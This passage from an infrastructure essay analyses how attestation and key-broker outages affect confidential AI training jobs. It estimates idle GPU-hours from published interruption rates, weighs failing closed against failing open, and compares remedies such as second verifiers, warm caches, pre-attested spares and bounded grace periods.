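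The identity failure lasted almost six hours, or twelve counting the storage problem that led to it. *Azure outage disrupts VMs and identity services for over 10 hours* (Singal, 2026) gives a shorter total because Microsoft originally dated the start to 19:46. A training job in East US that lost a node at 18:30 might have been unable to create a replacement that evening, and then unable to get the replacement's key until morning. A job that kept running would have had trouble only if it needed a new identity token, for instance to write a checkpoint to storage.

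When an attestation verifier comes back after an outage, every node that has been waiting will try again. Random delays and a controlled pace are therefore as important then as at first launch, and the verifier's operator needs a way to block traffic and readmit it slowly.

### How likely an outage is to stop a running job

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, 419 of them unexpected. That is 7.8 unexpected interruptions per day, or λ = 0.323 per hour.

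If interruptions arrive independently at this rate and every one requires attestation, an outage of *L* hours stops a running job with probability

*P* = 1 − e^(−λ*L*).

This gives 28% for a one-hour outage and 80% for five hours. The job trains until the first interruption and then waits for the outage to end, so the expected idle time is

*I* = *L* − (1 − e^(−λ*L*))/λ,

or 2.5 hours for a five-hour outage. For 16,384 GPUs, that is about 41,000 GPU-hours.

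Reliability has improved since then. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs, while the Llama 3 figure works out to 3.8 in the same units. At the newer rate, 2,048 nodes would have 4.7 interruptions per day, or 0.196 per hour.

ByteDance's figures are similar. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the incidents that the company's system resolved in two jobs on a cluster of 1,200 eight-GPU machines. If both jobs used the whole cluster, the rates were about 1.4 and 2.6 incidents per 1,000 machines per day, excluding planned code changes. *SIGMA* (2025) covers smaller jobs of 1,440 to 2,048 accelerators. Their longest run without a failure rose from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours in July, but these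 are each month's best runs, so they don't give an average failure rate.

Some interruptions need only a program restart. In Salpekar and colleagues' list of causes, software bugs, timeouts in the communication library and network faults make up 21%, and nodes can probably recover from most of these in place. Nearly all the rest are hardware faults, kernel faults, reboots and maintenance, which usually require a reboot or a different machine. In ByteDance's two jobs, the system replaced machines in 223 of 249 unplanned incidents, or 90%. But across 19 large jobs, Wan and colleagues found that immediately removing a machine resolved only 33% of failures, while retrying resolved 23%.

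If a share *s* of interruptions needs attestation, *s*λ replaces λ in both formulas. The table covers several values of *s*, of which 80% is the most plausible.

| Interruption rate | Share needing attestation | 1-hour outage stops the job | 5-hour outage stops the job | Expected idle time, 5-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 2024 | 100% | 28% | 80% | 2.5 hours |
| Llama 3, 2024 | 80% | 23% | 73% | 2.2 hours |
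| Meta, 2026 | 100% | 18% | 63% | 1.8 hours |
| Meta, 2026 | 80% | 15% | 54% | 1.5 hours |
| Meta, 2026 | One third | 6% | 28% | 0.7 hours |

Long outages cause most of the idle time. For a short outage, the expected idle time is roughly *s*λ*L*²/2, so doubling the outage's length quadruples the idle time. NVIDIA's target allows 7.2 hours of downtime a month. With the newer rate and an 80% share, a single outage of that length would idle a running job for an expected 2.9 hours, while twelve outages of 36 minutes each would idle it for about 20 minutes in total.

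An outage that affects one host, like Phala's, is unlikely to stop a running job. At Meta's newer rate, a given server has about a 0.03% chance of an interruption within 201 minutes. But across a job with 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. If 80% of those failures need attestation, a general outage of only half an hour has about a three in four chance of stopping the job.

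The formulas assume that outages and interruptions are unrelated, which isn't always true. On 7 February 2026, a power failure at an Azure data centre in the West US region disrupted virtual machines, storage and Azure Confidential Computing together. A cluster there could have lost all its nodes and the services they needed to restart. Keeping a copy of the verifier and the key broker at another site reduces this risk.

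### The case for failing closed

NVIDIA's reference architecture for running proprietary models on Kubernetes, last updated on 1 June 2026, requires workloads to fail closed. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists the tests a deployment should pass. If Trustee, the key broker or the key store is down, the workload must stop with an error the operator can act on. If collateral is missing or expired, attestation must fail before the broker releases a key.

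NVIDIA wrote these rules for serving models, where failing closed does less damage than in training. It recommends replication to keep services available, and a service with ten copies of a model loses a tenth of its capacity if one copy can't restart. If one node in a synchronous training job can't restart, the whole job stops until that node returns.

Failing open, where the broker releases keys whenever the verifier doesn't answer, would defeat the purpose of attestation. A hostile operator often controls the network between the cluster and the verifier, so it could block the connection, start an ordinary virtual machine and receive the key to the weights. Confirming that the outage is real wouldn't solve this, because the operator could wait for a real one.

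Idle GPUs cost little compared with stolen weights. With the newer rate and an 80% share, a five-hour outage wastes an expected 25,000 GPU-hours on a running job, or about $75,000 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. If the weights are worth $100 million, failing open is worthwhile only if the chance of theft during the outage is below about one in 1,300. A first launch that waits the full five hours costs about $246,000, but the chance of theft would still have to be below one in 400. An owner who runs the data centre and trusts its staff might accept those odds, but they look too risky on rented servers.

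The fail-closed rule applies to releasing keys, so a running job can continue on nodes that already hold them. The rule also allows the use of stored revocation answers that haven't expired.

### What each remedy covers

The remedies differ mainly in which failures they cover. The table assumes that the outage begins while the job is running.

| Failure | Second verifier | Warm cache | Spare nodes attested in advance | Bounded grace period |
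|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier down or throttling | Yes | No | Yes | Periodic checks only |
| Vendor's collateral service down | Only with separate collateral | Yes, until files expire | Yes | Yes, if it covers expired files |
| Key broker or identity service down | No | No | Yes, if spares hold the keys | No |
| One host can't produce evidence | No | No | Yes | Periodic checks only |
| Every node reboots during a verifier outage | Yes | No | No | No |

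A second verifier helps most when it shares few dependencies with the first. Suppose two verifiers are each available 99% of the time, but both need an OCSP service that is also available 99% of the time. If failures are independent, the second verifier raises overall availability from 98% to 99%, and a third would add almost nothing.

A warm cache removes the shared dependence on the vendor, but the cache itself can fail. An earlier edition of Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an Azure OpenAI incident in Sweden in January 2026. Some unusually large and busy cache entries refreshed faster than normal, and the cache slowed until requests timed out. The service then queried the database behind the cache so heavily that the database failed too. An attestation cache should therefore limit how many refreshes run at once.

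Attesting nodes before the job needs them covers the widest range of failures. ByteDance keeps spare machines for faster recovery, though they are not confidential. Each spare runs self-checks, installs its software and then sleeps until the job needs it. Wan and colleagues set the number of spares to cover 99% of expected simultaneous failures, which means four spares for 1,024 machines. On a confidential cluster, each spare could also attest and fetch its keys before going to sleep. Any test that resets the GPU would have to run before attestation.

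With the newer rate and an 80% share, a job without spares has a 54% chance of stopping during a five-hour outage. One attested spare reduces this to 19%, two to less than 5%, and four to about 0.1%. Four spares are only 0.2% of the cluster, but over a month they take up 23,000 GPU-hours, nearly as much as the expected loss from one five-hour outage. They are easier to justify if the operator wants them for ordinary hardware failures anyway.

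These figures assume that each failure uses up one spare. ByteDance sometimes removes a whole group of eight machines because that is quicker than finding the faulty one. During an attestation outage, the operator should take the time to find the faulty machine, because the healthy ones still hold their keys and the spares are hard to replace.

Attesting early can also help at first launch, but only if the job then runs in the same VMs, because any new VMs the scheduler creates would have to attest again. A cautious operator would leave the previous job running until a test node has attested and received a key, so that a verifier outage doesn't leave the whole cluster idle.

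The training software can also reduce the damage. Salpekar and colleagues divide a job into replicas, each with thousands of GPUs, and let the others continue when one fails. If a 16,384-GPU job had four replicas, the expected loss from a five-hour outage would fall from 25,000 GPU-hours to about 7,500. Their tests on 256 GPUs suggest that such recoveries don't significantly affect the final model, though a replica missing for hours is a harder case than one that returns in minutes.

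Postponing planned restarts does no harm. Pareekh Jain, an analyst Singal quotes, advises companies to freeze non-essential changes during a cloud outage. For a training job, such changes include driver updates, host maintenance and any code change that would create new VMs.

A bounded grace period is most useful for periodic checks. A node that passed its last check could keep running for, say, six hours if the verifier doesn't respond, but would have to stop at once if the verifier rejected it. Six hours would have covered Azure's identity failure, which was three minutes shorter. The owner's clock should measure the period, and repeated timeouts shouldn't extend it.

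Extending the grace period to expired collateral is riskier and would fail NVIDIA's acceptance test. An owner who allows it should accept only collateral that expired recently, and only after confirming with the vendor that the outage is real. The verifier should still require a fresh nonce, valid signatures and the expected measurements from every node, because a machine that can't provide those may not be confidential.
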